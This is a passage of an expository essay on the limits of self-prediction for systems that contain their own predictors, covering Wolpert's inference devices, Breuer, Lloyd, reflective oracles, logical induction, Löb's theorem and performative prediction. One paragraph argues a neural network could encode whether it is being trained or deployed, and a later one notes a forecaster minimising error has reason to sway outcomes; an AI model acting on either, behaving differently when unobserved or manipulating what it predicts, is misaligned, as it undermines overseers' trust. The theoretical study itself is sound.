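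These theorems concern guaranteed success, but Wolpert also defines a measure of accuracy for predictors that sometimes make mistakes. For each question, he takes the setup in which the device does best and averages the product of its answer and the correct answer, each 1 or −1. This average is 1 if the device is always right, 0 if it does no better than a coin toss, and −1 if it is always wrong. The accuracy is the mean of these averages over all the questions. Every device has an accuracy of exactly 0 about its own conclusion, because it is always right on one question and always wrong on the other.

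His probabilistic limit applies to two devices that each have two setups. If the setups are statistically independent and equally likely, the product of the devices' accuracies about each other is at most 1/4. For example, each device can have an accuracy of 1/2 by answering one of two questions about the other perfectly and the second no better than chance. The formulas in his proof also imply that the two accuracies can't add up to more than 1 in this case, so if one device infers the other perfectly, the other has an accuracy of 0.

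How well two devices can infer each other depends heavily on whether their setups are independent. Wolpert later constructed two distinguishable devices that infer each other with accuracies arbitrarily close to 1. Every combination of their setups is possible, but one occurs almost all the time. If that combination has a probability of 94 per cent and the other three have 2 per cent each, both accuracies are about 0.98. The theorem about distinguishable devices still holds, because neither accuracy can reach 1, but it has little practical effect. A finance department and auditors who almost always follow the same routine could forecast each other's conclusions very well.

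### A forecast of validity that makes itself false

The forecasts so far have been of values, such as the colour of a light. A system can also make false a forecast about whether one of its coarse-grainings will hold. The following small example illustrates this but is not a published theorem.

A system contains a predictor and two bits, a and b. A coin toss sets b at every tick. The coarse-graining keeps a and discards b. At the start, the predictor announces whether this coarse-graining will be closed, and the announcement does not change afterwards. If the predictor announces "a will be closed", a becomes a XOR b at each tick, which is 1 when exactly one of the two bits is 1. If it announces "a will not be closed", a keeps its value.

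| a and b now | Next a, after "a will be closed" | Next a, after "a will not be closed" |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1 |

After the first announcement, the states (0, 0) and (0, 1) have the same value of a but lead to different next values of a. No rule that uses a alone can predict both, so a is not closed. After the second announcement, a never changes, so it is closed. Both announcements are therefore false. In Wolpert's terms, with Y = 1 standing for "closed", the correct answer to whether a will be closed is −Y in every worldline.

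The first announcement is wrong by a wide margin. The next a can be predicted with certainty from b, but no better than a coin toss from a alone. Discarding b therefore loses one bit of information per tick, the maximum possible for a single bit. An announcement of "nearly closed" would also be false if the system treated it the same way as "closed".

A predictor that can read both bits can still forecast every value of a correctly, because it can work out the next a under either announcement and nothing in this system makes those forecasts false. In the three-bit system, P predicted A perfectly, but A was still not a closed description. Here, predicting a perfectly does not even enable the predictor to announce correctly whether a is closed.

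The example judges a only by the states that can occur after the announcement. If we also counted the states in which the predictor had made the opposite announcement, a would fail the exact test, and "a will not be closed" would always be true. An announcement can't make a forecast about the rule as a whole false in this way, because no announcement changes the rule. But someone planning ahead usually wants to know whether a description will work in the conditions that actually follow.

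A firm could behave like this system without anyone meaning to contradict the forecast. Suppose the finance director announces that "within budget" and "over budget" will be reliable categories next year. Departments might then hide their overspending in details she no longer checks. If she instead announced that the categories would be unreliable, the extra checks that followed might make departments keep so closely to their budgets that the categories worked well.

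### How far the argument reaches

The argument about the box needs two conditions, which Rummens and Cuypers state separately. The forecast must reach the system before it acts, and the system must then do the opposite of what was forecast. A box with two lights can respond to a forecast in four ways: it can always flash red, always flash green, flash the forecast colour or flash the other colour. Only the last response makes every forecast false. If the box flashes the forecast colour, either forecast would come true.

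A predictor can also avoid the first condition by keeping its forecast secret. In the a-and-b example, suppose the system behaves the same way when it receives no forecast as when it receives "a will not be closed". A predictor that knows this can write "a will be closed" on paper, seal it in an envelope and be right.

The predictor could also abstain by announcing that it can give no true answer. Wolpert's framework doesn't allow this, because a device must answer yes or no in every worldline. A predictor that abstains avoids being wrong but is no longer universal.

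The predictor could give more information with a conditional forecast, such as "If I say that a will be closed, it won't be, and if I say that it won't be, it will." This forecast is true, and the system has no built-in response to it. The system could make it false only by changing how it responds to the two simple announcements. A designer could build a system that did this, but the predictor could then describe that reaction in a longer conditional. Probabilistic forecasts can also sometimes remain accurate after the system reacts to them.

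Listeners who know that a system always does the opposite of the forecast can reverse what they hear. If the predictor feeds "green" to the box, they know the light will be red. For a related reason, Wolpert doesn't measure accuracy by the amount of information in an answer. A device that is always wrong gives as much information as one that is always right. The diagonal argument therefore rules out a true announcement, but it doesn't stop people from learning what will happen.

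The argument may not be about prediction, because a box that turns one input into another output is nothing unusual, and its input is false only because people read it as a forecast. Ismael replies that the puzzle can be stated without forecasts, as a causal chain in which information that determines an event reaches a system built to prevent that event. She is right that the chain is physical, but whether a particular announcement is false still depends on a convention. If everyone agreed that "green" meant red, every announcement to the same box would be true, unless someone rewired the box to respond to the new meaning.

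Even when the system does not oppose its forecasts, Wolpert's theorem implies that no predictor can infer its own answer, but few forecasters need to. The theorem does not prevent a predictor from correctly forecasting that A and B will stay equal in the three-bit system, or that a firm's budget categories will hold.

Keeping a forecast from affecting behaviour is hardest for a system that uses its forecasts to decide what to do. A firm that plans on the assumption that its budget categories will hold, for example, has already let that forecast affect its behaviour. This always meets the first condition but not always the second, since a firm can act on a forecast without making it false.

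## What a predictor can know of itself with limited memory and time

An embedded predictor can fail even if nothing in the system reacts to its forecasts. It may have too few states to record what the whole system is doing, too little memory to specify the coarse-graining it needs, or too little time to finish the forecast before the event.

### Distinguishing the system's present states

In *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, Breuer (1995) proved that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains it. The result holds for classical and quantum systems, whether or not they involve chance.

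In the classical case, everything an observer has recorded is part of its own physical state. Let R(x) be the observer's state when the whole system is in microstate x. If R(x) = R(y) for two different microstates x and y, the observer's records are the same in both, so it can't tell which one is actual. Such pairs exist because, as *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) points out, the observer has fewer degrees of freedom (quantities that can vary independently) than the whole system.

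In the three-bit system, A and B swap values at every tick and P copies the old value of A. Suppose the observer now consists of A and P, so only B lies outside it.

| Observer's bits (A, P) | Microstates (A, B, P) that agree on them |
|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 000 and 010 |
| 0, 1 | 001 and 011 |
| 1, 0 | 100 and 110 |
| 1, 1 | 101 and 111 |

The system has eight states and the observer has four, so the observer can distinguish at most four possibilities at once. The two microstates in each row differ only in B, and nothing in A or P shows which is actual.

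But after one tick, P equals B, so only 000, 011, 100 and 111 can occur. Each is in a different row, so the observer can tell them apart. This doesn't contradict Breuer's theorem, which applies only when two possible states agree on the observer's part. The observer gains this knowledge by losing other information. For example, 000 and 001 both lead to 000, so P's earlier value is lost. Under a rule that never merged microstates, all eight would remain possible and some would always share a row.

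The theorem also allows exact knowledge of some coarse-grainings. The observer can tell which macrostate the system is in if no row of the table is split between cells. Such a coarse-graining has at most four cells. Of the 4,140 partitions, 15 meet this condition, including the partition by the value of A and the partition by whether A and P are equal. The partition by whether A and B are equal has only two cells but fails the condition, because 000 and 010 share a row and fall in different cells. After the first tick, the observer can find out whether A and B are equal by comparing A with P.

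Breuer's theorem limits forecasts of a coarse-graining's value more than forecasts of whether the coarse-graining will hold. To know whether A equals B, the observer must distinguish some microstates from others. But this coarse-graining is closed because of the rule alone, in all eight microstates, so the observer could be right about its closure with the same record in every state. The observer needs information about the present state only when validity depends on that state. For example, the coarse-graining that keeps A and P is closed only after the first tick.

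Self-measurement may also change the state the observer is trying to measure. Svozil (2016), in *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation*, notes that in classical physics one can make this disturbance as small as one likes, for example by coupling a very light measuring part to a very heavy object. In quantum physics the measuring part and the object must exchange at least one quantum, so the disturbance has a minimum.

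### Limits on observing one's own reliability

Aerts, in *Undecidable classical properties of observers* (2005), argues for a limit on observers that doesn't come from their size. Aerts calls a property classical if a system either definitely has it or definitely lacks it, so a classical property divides the system's states into two cells. An observer observes such a property perfectly if its answer is right whichever state the system is in. The observer must also have a state in which it swaps yes and no, because its yes is uninformative if it would have said yes anyway.

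Aerts then argues that an observer can't perfectly observe its own perfection. Suppose it can. In the swapped state it reports that it is not perfect. If the report is right, the observer has judged itself perfectly, so the report is wrong. Since Aerts defines a state by all the properties a system has in it, the observer can't perfectly observe its own state either.

More memory would not help, because the property in question has only two cells. But the argument depends on the swapped state, much as Wolpert's proof about inference devices depends on asking a device whether its own answer is no. Breuer's argument requires only two states in which the observer's part is the same. Aerts accepts that real observers can be right with high probability and that a second observer can check the first, although the second then faces the same problem about itself.

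*Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems* (Fields, Glazebrook and Levin, 2024) argues more broadly, from the physics of measurement, that no system can determine its own complete input-output behaviour or that of its components. A measurement has meaning only relative to a standard, such as a metre stick, which some physical system must embody. The paper argues that any standard of interest has more degrees of freedom than the measurements made with it can count, so a system can't use the standard to determine how the standard itself works. Adding a supervising component doesn't help, because the same limit applies to the supervisor.

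Fields and colleagues conclude that the models systems have of themselves are rules of thumb, which a system can learn only with the help of its environment and can't test by its own observations. One of their examples is the network of genes that regulate one another in a cell. The network receives only a coarse-grained summary of the cell state it is altering, and can't distinguish changes that came from outside the cell from changes that came from within it. Another example is the story people tell about who they are, which Fields and colleagues regard as a coarse-grained account that the brain constructs after the fact.

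The claim about testing goes beyond what their theorem shows. For classical systems, they trace the theorem to Edward Moore's result that no finite series of measurements can reveal the full function of a sealed box. But a system that can't determine its complete behaviour may still discover that a particular model of it is wrong. For example, if a firm's model of itself implies that no department overspends two quarters in a row, the firm can refute the model by finding a department in its accounts that did.

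They also claim that an artificial neural network can't represent to itself whether someone is training it or using it. In their example, the network receives a control bit that selects the mode, but it can use this bit only to switch modes. But a network whose other inputs differ between training and use could encode that difference like any other.

### The memory needed to specify a coarse-graining

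A predictor that can't distinguish every state of the system might still report which descriptions of it will hold, but only if it can specify those descriptions. There are 2⁸ = 256 ways to assign the eight microstates of the three-bit system to two cells. Two of these leave a cell empty, and the rest form pairs that differ only in the names of the cells, so there are 127 two-cell coarse-grainings. A predictor with four states has at most four distinct outputs, so whatever code it uses, at least 123 of the coarse-grainings have no output of their own.

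As a system grows, the memory needed to specify an arbitrary two-cell coarse-graining of it quickly outgrows the system's own memory. A system with n microstates has 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 such coarse-grainings. A ten-bit system has 1,024 microstates, so specifying an arbitrary one takes 1,023 bits, about a hundred times the memory of the whole system.

The predictor could give a longer answer by printing two bits at a time. Four successive outputs have 256 combinations, more than enough for 127 coarse-grainings. But the predictor has no room to store earlier outputs, so someone outside must keep them. If the system is also deterministic and isolated from its surroundings, its starting microstate fixes everything it will print. Eight microstates therefore allow at most eight output sequences, however long they are. Coin tosses would produce more sequences but wouldn't guarantee correct ones.

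Longer outputs therefore help only if information enters from outside, for example as a question. If someone outside keeps track of which coarse-graining the question is about, the predictor needs only one bit to answer whether that coarse-graining is closed.

The predictor also doesn't need a separate output for every coarse-graining, only for those worth using. In the three-bit system, 18 of the 127 two-cell coarse-grainings are closed. Fifteen of these are trivial, because the system is never in one of the two cells after the first tick. The other three record whether A and B are equal, whether both are 0, and whether both are 1. A four-state predictor has enough outputs to report any of the three, provided that its designer has already found them and assigned each an output.

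Useful coarse-grainings of large systems can have short descriptions. "The number of 1s is even" specifies a two-cell coarse-graining of a ten-bit system or a million-bit one, and "the number of molecules in the first chamber" specifies a closed description of the Ehrenfest gas. Most coarse-grainings have no short description, because there are fewer than 2ᵏ descriptions shorter than k bits. Descriptions shorter than 20 bits cover at most about a million of the roughly 2¹⁰²³ two-cell coarse-grainings of a ten-bit system. So a small predictor can't represent most coarse-grainings of its own system, but the valid ones may be among those it can represent.

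If a system's rule is short, the predictor can also describe a closed coarse-graining by giving the rule and the coarse-graining's position in an ordered list of all the closed ones. For the two-cell coarse-grainings of the three-bit system, the position takes five bits instead of the seven needed to choose among all 127. This description saves memory but takes longer to use, because the predictor has to repeat the search to find out which coarse-graining it refers to.

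### A program that contains its own description

A predictor that calculates its own future needs a description of itself. Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem shows that a program can use a complete description of itself without storing an endless series of descriptions, each describing the next. For any computation that takes a program's text as input, there is a program that performs the computation on its own text.

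An ordinary sentence can do something similar:

*Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"*

Anyone who follows this instruction will write out the whole instruction. The same words serve once as a command and once as text to copy, which avoids the endless series.

The theorem states that for every computable function f that turns programs into programs, there is a program n that computes the same thing as f(n). Svozil uses this to construct a program that prints its own description. Let f(y) be the program that ignores its input and prints y. A computer can write out f(y) for any y, so f is computable. By the theorem, some program n does the same thing as f(n), so n prints n.

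The recursion theorem doesn't conflict with Breuer's theorem. A program's text stays the same while it runs, but its present state also includes its working memory, which keeps changing. The recursion theorem also assumes that the computer can use as much memory as it needs.

Svozil warns that a complete self-description is "no entitlement to omniscience", because the halting problem still rules out a general method for predicting what the program will do. A system that doesn't start with its own description may also be unable to find it, since no algorithm can always infer a system's rule from its behaviour.

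### Why a self-simulation can finish too late

If every decision has a deadline, the halting problem no longer prevents prediction, because a predictor can simulate the decider up to the deadline and see what it does. But *A Turing test for free will* (Lloyd, 2013) shows that no general method of this kind is always fast enough. The paper models a decider, which may be a person, a dog or a computer, as a program that answers yes or no. Failing to answer by the deadline counts as no.

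Suppose a decider must answer yes or no within 100 steps, and a predictor is supposed to forecast any decider's answer within 90. The recursion theorem lets us write a decider that runs the predictor on the decider's own description, then uses the remaining ten steps to give the opposite answer, making the forecast false. If the predictor instead needs 200 steps, this decider runs out of time, and a missing answer counts as no. The predictor can then correctly forecast no, but only after the deadline. This is a precise version of the race between predictor and person that David Lewis and Jane Richardson described in their reply to Scriven.

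In Lloyd's proof, the deadline T grows with the length of the decider's description and the length of the problem. Any general method must take more than T steps for some decisions, although time proportional to T² is enough to compute the opposite answers used in the proof. Lloyd also considers predictors that may make mistakes. Without a deadline, any given method must sometimes fail, but better methods can fail less often.

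Lloyd applies the argument to deciders that simulate themselves and concludes that simulating oneself is less efficient than just making the decision. He sometimes writes as if anyone who wants to know a decision must do at least as much work as the decider, but the proof shows only that every general method is too slow for some decisions. A method for one particular decider may still be very fast.

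Lloyd gives an example from his own life. At a restaurant in Santa Fe, he would study the menu for a long time and then always order the same half plate of chile rellenos. His wife always knew what he would order. He could have predicted it too, by remembering his earlier orders instead of simulating his own deliberation.

Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, conjecture that for most programs, a universal computer can reproduce the output only through some form of step-by-step simulation. This is closer to Lloyd's stronger claim. Unlike computational irreducibility, it would apply even to slow predictions that arrive after the event. They could not settle the conjecture.

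Forecasting the complete state of a system is harder than forecasting a yes-or-no decision, and a computer embedded in that system can never do it in time. Wolpert (2024) proves this in *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis*, which studies the idea that our universe is a program running on a computer. His model universe consists of a computer with expandable memory and the computer's environment. The universe follows computable, deterministic rules, and the computer can run any program. Wolpert allows this universe to be a coarse-grained part of a larger one.

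The recursion theorem implies that, for any future time t, some program can use the environment's starting state to compute the state at t of both the environment and the computer running it, taking its own activity into account. In the journal version, *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis* (2025), Wolpert concludes that we might be in a simulation that we are running ourselves. He shows only that this is logically possible under his assumptions and does not claim that our universe meets them.

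The computer always finishes such a simulation after t. Let w be the environment's state at time t and n the contents of the computer's memory at that time. Once the simulation is complete, the memory contains only the result and no longer changes. If the computer had finished by time t, its memory would have to satisfy

n = ⟨w, n⟩,

where ⟨w, n⟩ is a single string that encodes both w and n. This string must include everything in n as well as a description of the environment, so it is longer than n, and the equation can't hold. The proof assumes only that the environment has more than one possible state.

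As in Breuer's theorem, the part has too little memory to hold a complete record of the present state of the whole. The memory of Wolpert's computer can grow, so it can later hold a complete record of an earlier moment, but too late to predict that moment.

Wolpert also describes ways for a computer to simulate itself that he regards as cheating. In one, the computer stores the environment's starting state and then only counts ticks until t. This makes its own state at t easy to write down, and it can work out the environment's state afterwards. In a cruder version, the computer waits until t and copies the environment's state instead of predicting it. Wolpert excludes this version by requiring that the environment stop influencing the computer well before t. The counting version still meets this requirement, and it shows that a predictor can make itself easier to predict by doing less.

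### How a part can outrun the whole

Wolpert's proof of the delay depends on the output including the computer's entire memory. A forecast of one large-scale variable doesn't have to include all of that memory, so the contradiction doesn't arise. Krumm and Müller mention Kepler's laws, which describe the orbit of a gas planet well without tracking its molecules. Astronomers are part of the solar system, yet they can calculate the planets' positions ten years ahead in less than ten years.

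A closed coarse-graining lets a predictor get ahead in this way if the rule for its macrostates is easy to compute. An observer that finds A and B equal in the three-bit system knows they will still be equal a million ticks later. But merging the few equivalent block symbols of rule 146 gives a description that is closed yet no easier to predict than the original. The predictor's activity must also not disturb the variable, and the variable, unlike the answer of Lloyd's contrary decider, must not depend on the forecast.

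Delay does less harm to a forecast of whether a coarse-graining will hold than to a forecast of a particular value. A forecast that a light will be red at noon is useless if it arrives at one o'clock. But if a predictor takes a thousand ticks to prove that a coarse-graining is closed, it can rely on the result at every later tick, as long as the system's rule stays the same.

A predictor can also gain time by running faster than the process it predicts, because Lloyd's theorem is about computational steps, not seconds. If a computer runs a thousand steps of one program for every step of another, the faster program may finish simulating the slower one before the slower one ends, even without a shortcut. A predictor can use this speed advantage to predict other parts of the system, but not itself, because it can't run faster than itself.

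In an online forum, two people disagreed about how much a part of a system can predict about the whole. One argued that a map inside a territory can't predict the territory's full evolution before it happens if that evolution is computationally irreducible, but can get ahead "locally" by discarding information. The other replied that "locally" could mean an entire galaxy for aeons. In their example, a small agent inside a galaxy turned into a computer could predict events in the computation far in advance while ignoring solar flares and other outside events. The agent would only have to answer specific questions before the events took place, not list every event beforehand. In the extreme case the computer does nothing, and even a human could predict that. The first participant accepted that a local region could be any size short of the whole, but maintained that there are limits to what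 real agents can predict.

Neither size nor duration sets a general limit on prediction. An idle computer is as easy to predict over a billion years as over a minute, if nothing disturbs it. But it is this predictable because its designers decide what happens inside it. If it ran arbitrary programs at full speed, then by Lloyd's argument any general predictor inside it would finish too late for some of them.

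Designers can make an ordinary computer predictable in the same way. Suppose a scheduling program runs ten jobs in a fixed rotation, starting with job 1 at tick 1 and giving each job one tick per turn. The job running now determines which one runs next, whatever the jobs are computing, so "which job is running" is a closed coarse-graining. The scheduler can work out which job will run at tick 1,000,007 by dividing by ten and taking the remainder, which gives job 7. It can forecast this part of its own behaviour exactly and long in advance, even if it can't predict what the jobs will produce.

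The designers give up some flexibility in return, since an urgent job can't run before its turn and a long one can't keep the processor until it is done. If the scheduler instead let each job run until it finished, the order would still be fixed, but job 7's starting tick would depend on how long the previous six jobs took, which no general method could always forecast in time.

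## Forecasts that change the behaviour they describe

A forecaster who knows how a system will react to a forecast can look for one that stays true after the reaction.

### Allowing for the reaction

Two papers from 1954 applied this idea to public forecasts: *The Predictability of Social Events* by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions* by Herbert Simon. In Simon's example, a published poll changes votes because some people switch to the likely winner and others to the likely loser. Both papers conclude that a correct public forecast exists if people react continuously, so that a small change in the forecast causes only a small change in what they do. Such a forecast is a fixed point because it remains true after people have reacted to it.

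Suppose a firm's finance director announces a probability p that "within budget" and "over budget" will be nearly closed categories next year. The higher p is, the less carefully the departments report their spending, and the true probability becomes 0.9 − 0.6p.

| Announced probability that the categories will hold | True probability after the announcement |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.72 |
| 0.5625 | 0.5625 |
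| 0.9 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.3 |

A correct announcement must satisfy p = 0.9 − 0.6p, so 1.6p = 0.9 and the only correct value is p = 0.5625. This is not much help to her, because the categories then have only slightly better than even odds of holding.

Let f(p) be the true probability of an event after a forecaster announces p. Because f(p) lies between 0 and 1, f(p) − p can't be negative at p = 0 or positive at p = 1. If f is continuous, the difference must be zero for some p, and announcing that p gives an accurate forecast. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the argument to forecasts of several numbers at once.

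The director might find the fixed point by repeatedly announcing the probability that resulted from her last announcement. If she starts at 0.9, her next announcements are 0.36, 0.684, 0.490 and 0.606. Each error is 0.6 times the size of the one before, so after ten revisions she is within about 0.002 of the fixed point. But this method can fail even when a fixed point exists. If the reaction were 1 − p, the correct announcement would be 0.5, but a director who started at 0.9 would alternate between 0.9 and 0.1 forever.

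Votes come in whole numbers, so no real electorate reacts continuously, but the argument still holds approximately. If each of 1,000 voters changes sides at a different published figure, one switch moves the result by at most 0.1 percentage points, so some forecast will be within 0.1 points of the result. The argument fails when many people switch at the same figure.

### Randomising at a threshold

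Suppose every department watches for the same announcement. If the director announces a probability of 0.5 or more that the categories will hold, the departments all relax and the true probability is 0.3. If she announces less than 0.5, they all take care and the true probability is 0.9. No announcement is then correct, because the true probability can only be 0.3 or 0.9, but announcing 0.3 makes it 0.9 and announcing 0.9 makes it 0.3.

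Chance can restore a consistent answer. Suppose the departments hear only a yes or no to the question "Is the probability greater than one half?" They relax at yes and take care at no. If the director answers yes with probability r, the overall probability that the categories will hold is

0.3r + 0.9(1 − r) = 0.9 − 0.6r.

With r = 2/3, this probability is exactly one half. Neither answer is then clearly right or wrong, so she can choose between them at random, and her random choice keeps the probability at one half.

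Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, use the same device to let programs ask questions about programs like themselves. An oracle, in the theory of computation, is an imaginary device that a program can consult for answers it may be unable to compute. A reflective oracle takes questions of the form "Is the probability that program T will output 1 greater than p?", where T may consult the same oracle. Its answers follow three rules:

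- If the probability is greater than p, the answer is yes.
- If the probability is less than p, the answer is no.
- If the probability equals p, the answer may be random, with fixed odds for each question.

We can test the rules on a machine that does the opposite of its forecast. The machine receives a yes-or-no forecast of whether it is more likely than not to output 1, then outputs 0 if the forecast is yes and 1 if it is no. If the forecast were always yes, the machine would always output 0, and if it were always no, the machine would always output 1, so both would break the rules. The forecast satisfies the rules only if it is yes half the time, which makes the machine output 1 half the time.

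A program can use the oracle to measure any probability of this kind by binary search. It first checks whether the probability is above one half, then above one quarter or three quarters, depending on the answer, and so on. Each answer halves the remaining range, so twenty queries narrow it to about a millionth. A query at the exact value gets a random answer, but the search still converges to the right number.

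The oracle's answers are correct only about the odds before it answers. After the departments hear yes, the categories have a 0.3 probability of holding, although yes was supposed to mean a probability above one half. Anyone who hears the answer and knows how the departments react can make a better forecast. Randomising makes the forecast consistent without making the categories any more reliable. Randomising also works only if the departments cannot foresee the random choice.

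No computer can serve as a reflective oracle, because the oracle has to give consistent answers even about programs that never finish. If a program sometimes runs forever, the oracle assigns those runs to the outputs 0 and 1 in some proportion. The original proof that such oracles exist used a fixed-point argument that gave no way to construct one. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein showed in 2016 that one such oracle is limit-computable, which means that a program can produce a series of guesses that settles on the right value, although no general method can tell when a guess is close enough.

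That result covered programs with two possible outputs. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) extends it to any finite number of outputs. The paper uses the oracle to solve a problem about players who learn to predict one another. A player who updates beliefs by Bayes' rule will learn to predict the others if its initial beliefs give some weight to the strategies they actually follow. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer called this condition a grain of truth in 1993. It is hard to meet because each player's best strategy depends on its beliefs about the others. Adding a missing strategy to one player's list of possibilities changes that player's best reply, which may then be missing from another player's list.

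Wyeth and colleagues construct a class of strategies that includes every computable strategy, as well as the best replies of players whose beliefs cover the whole class. Players who share a reflective oracle can therefore hold consistent beliefs about each other. This shows that consistent self-forecasts are possible in principle for an embedded predictor. It doesn't show how a part of the system could produce them by a deadline, since the oracle is outside the system and there is no guaranteed time by which its computable approximations will be accurate.

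### A market in statements about itself

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, describes a predictor that an ordinary computer can run, but far too slowly to be practical. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Some of these statements are about what programs will do, and since the predictor is itself a program, it can forecast its own probabilities.

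The probabilities are prices in an imaginary market. A share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents means a probability of 0.7. Each day a separate program publishes newly proved theorems, and traders place orders. A trader is any efficient program whose orders vary continuously with the prices. The predictor is a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

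The algorithm sets each day's prices in four steps:

1. It adds another trader from a list of all possible traders.
2. It limits how much each trader can lose.
3. It combines the traders' orders into those of a single large trader, giving each one a fixed share of the total.
4. It searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing, whichever way the open statements turn out.

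Suitable prices exist for the same reason that Simon's election forecast does. The price of a statement is raised if the combined trader would buy it and lowered if the trader would sell it. This adjustment is continuous, so Brouwer's theorem guarantees that some set of prices needs no further adjustment. At those prices the combined trader can gain almost nothing each day, so no trader within it can make unlimited profits.

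The market can also price a statement about its own price. The statement "Today's price of this statement is below 50 cents" is worth one dollar if true and zero if false. At 40 cents it is true, so a buyer makes 60 cents. At 60 cents it is false, so a seller makes 60 cents. If the market prices a new statement of this kind each day, traders who exploit such errors push the prices towards 50 cents. The price never equals the statement's value. At exactly 50 cents, the statement is false and a seller would profit. But a trader whose orders vary continuously with the price can't sell at 50 cents without also selling just below it, where the statement is true and sellers lose.

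A forecast of whether a coarse-graining will hold can take the same form. Suppose each day brings a new system with a coarse-graining that will be closed if and only if that day's market price for "it will be closed" is below 50 cents. A predictor that had to answer yes or no would be wrong every day. The market's prices approach 50 cents, where no efficient trader can exploit them, but they don't help anyone decide whether to rely on the coarse-graining.

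Logical inductors also learn to forecast their own later beliefs. If the market's forecast is that a statement will cost 70 cents next month, its price today should be close to 70 cents. Otherwise a trader could profit by buying or selling now and reversing the trade later. A logical inductor also comes to trust its later beliefs, in the sense that, assuming a later price above 70 cents, it already gives the statement a probability of about 0.7 or more.

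All of these guarantees are asymptotic. They cover how prices behave as the number of days goes to infinity, but set no deadline for any particular price to become good. The prices of the first million statements could all be badly wrong without violating the definition. A logical inductor inside a firm would eventually price statements about next year's budget categories well, but that might take many years longer than the firm lasts.

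### Why a system can't vouch for all its own proofs

Proofs would give firmer answers than prices. If a system proves that one of its coarse-grainings is closed, it seems it should be able to rely on the result. A general guarantee that whatever it proves is true might then be useful.

Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, implies that no consistent system that can do ordinary arithmetic and reason about its own proofs can prove that everything it can prove is true. By the theorem, if such a system can prove "If S is provable in this system, then S is true", it can already prove S. To prove that everything it can prove is true, it would have to prove this conditional for every statement S, including "0 = 1". It could then prove that 0 = 1, so it would be inconsistent.

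The theorem doesn't make any individual proof less reliable. A scheduling program can still prove that its rotation of jobs is closed and plan accordingly. A stronger system can prove that the scheduler's methods are sound, but it can't prove the same of its own methods. The difficulty arises when a system has to decide now whether to act on conclusions that it, or a successor using the same methods, will reach later. Logical inductors can have a weaker kind of trust in their future conclusions because they assign probabilities to them without having to prove them correct.

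### Regularities that depend on who relies on them

A system can also react when someone uses a description of it without announcing it. The economist Robert Lucas described the best-known case in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976). Economists had estimated relationships from past data and used them to predict the effects of new policies. Lucas objected that these relationships depend on how people make decisions, and people decide differently when policy changes.

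His critique applies to the relationship between inflation and unemployment. In a simple version, unemployment is 5 per cent when inflation is what people expect, and falls by half a point for each point of unexpected inflation. If inflation varies around 2 per cent and people always expect 2 per cent, then a year with 4 per cent inflation has 4 per cent unemployment. If a government saw this pattern and held inflation at 4 per cent permanently, people would come to expect it, and unemployment would return to 5 per cent.

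Inflation alone was a good guide to unemployment only because the discarded variable, expected inflation, did not change. When the government used this description, expected inflation changed. The same thing happens in the three-bit system, where the values of A and P can be used to predict their next values until someone flips P. In the economic example, adding expected inflation to the description would repair it. Lucas recommended building models from things that policy doesn't alter, such as people's preferences and available technology. Past data may not show whether a particular model has found such things, because the data may come entirely from periods in which nobody tested it.

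Other regularities hold because people rely on them. Suppose most of a firm's staff come into the office on Tuesdays because they expect to find their colleagues there. The day of the week then predicts attendance well. If nobody relied on the pattern, attendance would depend on each person's diary, and the day of the week would no longer be enough to predict it.

A description can therefore behave in four ways, depending on whether anyone relies on it.

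| | It holds when someone relies on it | It fails when someone relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| **It holds when nobody relies on it** | Whether A and B are equal in the three-bit system | Inflation as a guide to unemployment |
| **It fails when nobody relies on it** | The day of the week as a guide to office attendance | The value of A alone in the three-bit system |

A predictor that only observes a system before using a description can't distinguish the two entries in either row. It would accept the inflation pattern and reject the Tuesday pattern, and be wrong about both. To avoid these errors, it must either try relying on the description or model how the system would react.

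Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic and colleagues studied this kind of feedback in machine learning in *Performative Prediction* (2020). For example, a lender's model may predict that a borrower is likely to default, and the high interest rate that follows may make default more likely. They call a model performatively stable if it best fits the data that arise while it is in use. Repeatedly deploying a model and retraining it on the new data leads to a stable model if the measure of error is well behaved and the data change little enough in response to each change in the model. In the budget example, if we measure error by the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, the slope of the reaction must be between −1 and 1 to meet this condition. The slope is −0.6, so the director's repeated revisions converge.

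A stable forecast need not have the smallest error. Count the outcome as 1 if the budget categories hold and 0 if they don't. After an announcement of p, the expected squared error is

0.9 − 2.4p + 2.2p².

The error is smallest when the forecaster announces p ≈ 0.545, although the true probability after that announcement is about 0.573. The error is then 0.2455, compared with 0.2461 at the fixed point, 0.5625. The false announcement does better because it moves the true probability further from one half, which makes the outcome slightly easier to predict. The difference is tiny, but it gives a forecaster whose only aim is to minimise error a reason to influence the outcome.

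Stability is also weaker than closure. A stable model is the best one available in the conditions it creates, but it may still be poor. The fixed-point theorems don't guarantee that a firm can find a description to rely on, because a probability can change gradually, while a firm either uses a set of categories or doesn't. If it has two sets and departments hide their overspending from whichever one it uses, neither choice is self-consistent. Choosing between them at random each quarter would make it harder for departments to prepare, but they could still sometimes guess correctly.

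### Choosing among several fixed points

A reaction may have more than one fixed point. Suppose departments cooperate with the budget categories when they expect others to do so, and announcing a probability p makes the true probability 3p² − 2p³. The announcements 0, 0.5 and 1 are all correct. If the director starts at 0.6 and revises as before, her announcements rise to 0.648, 0.716 and 0.803 and approach 1. If she starts at 0.4, they fall towards 0.

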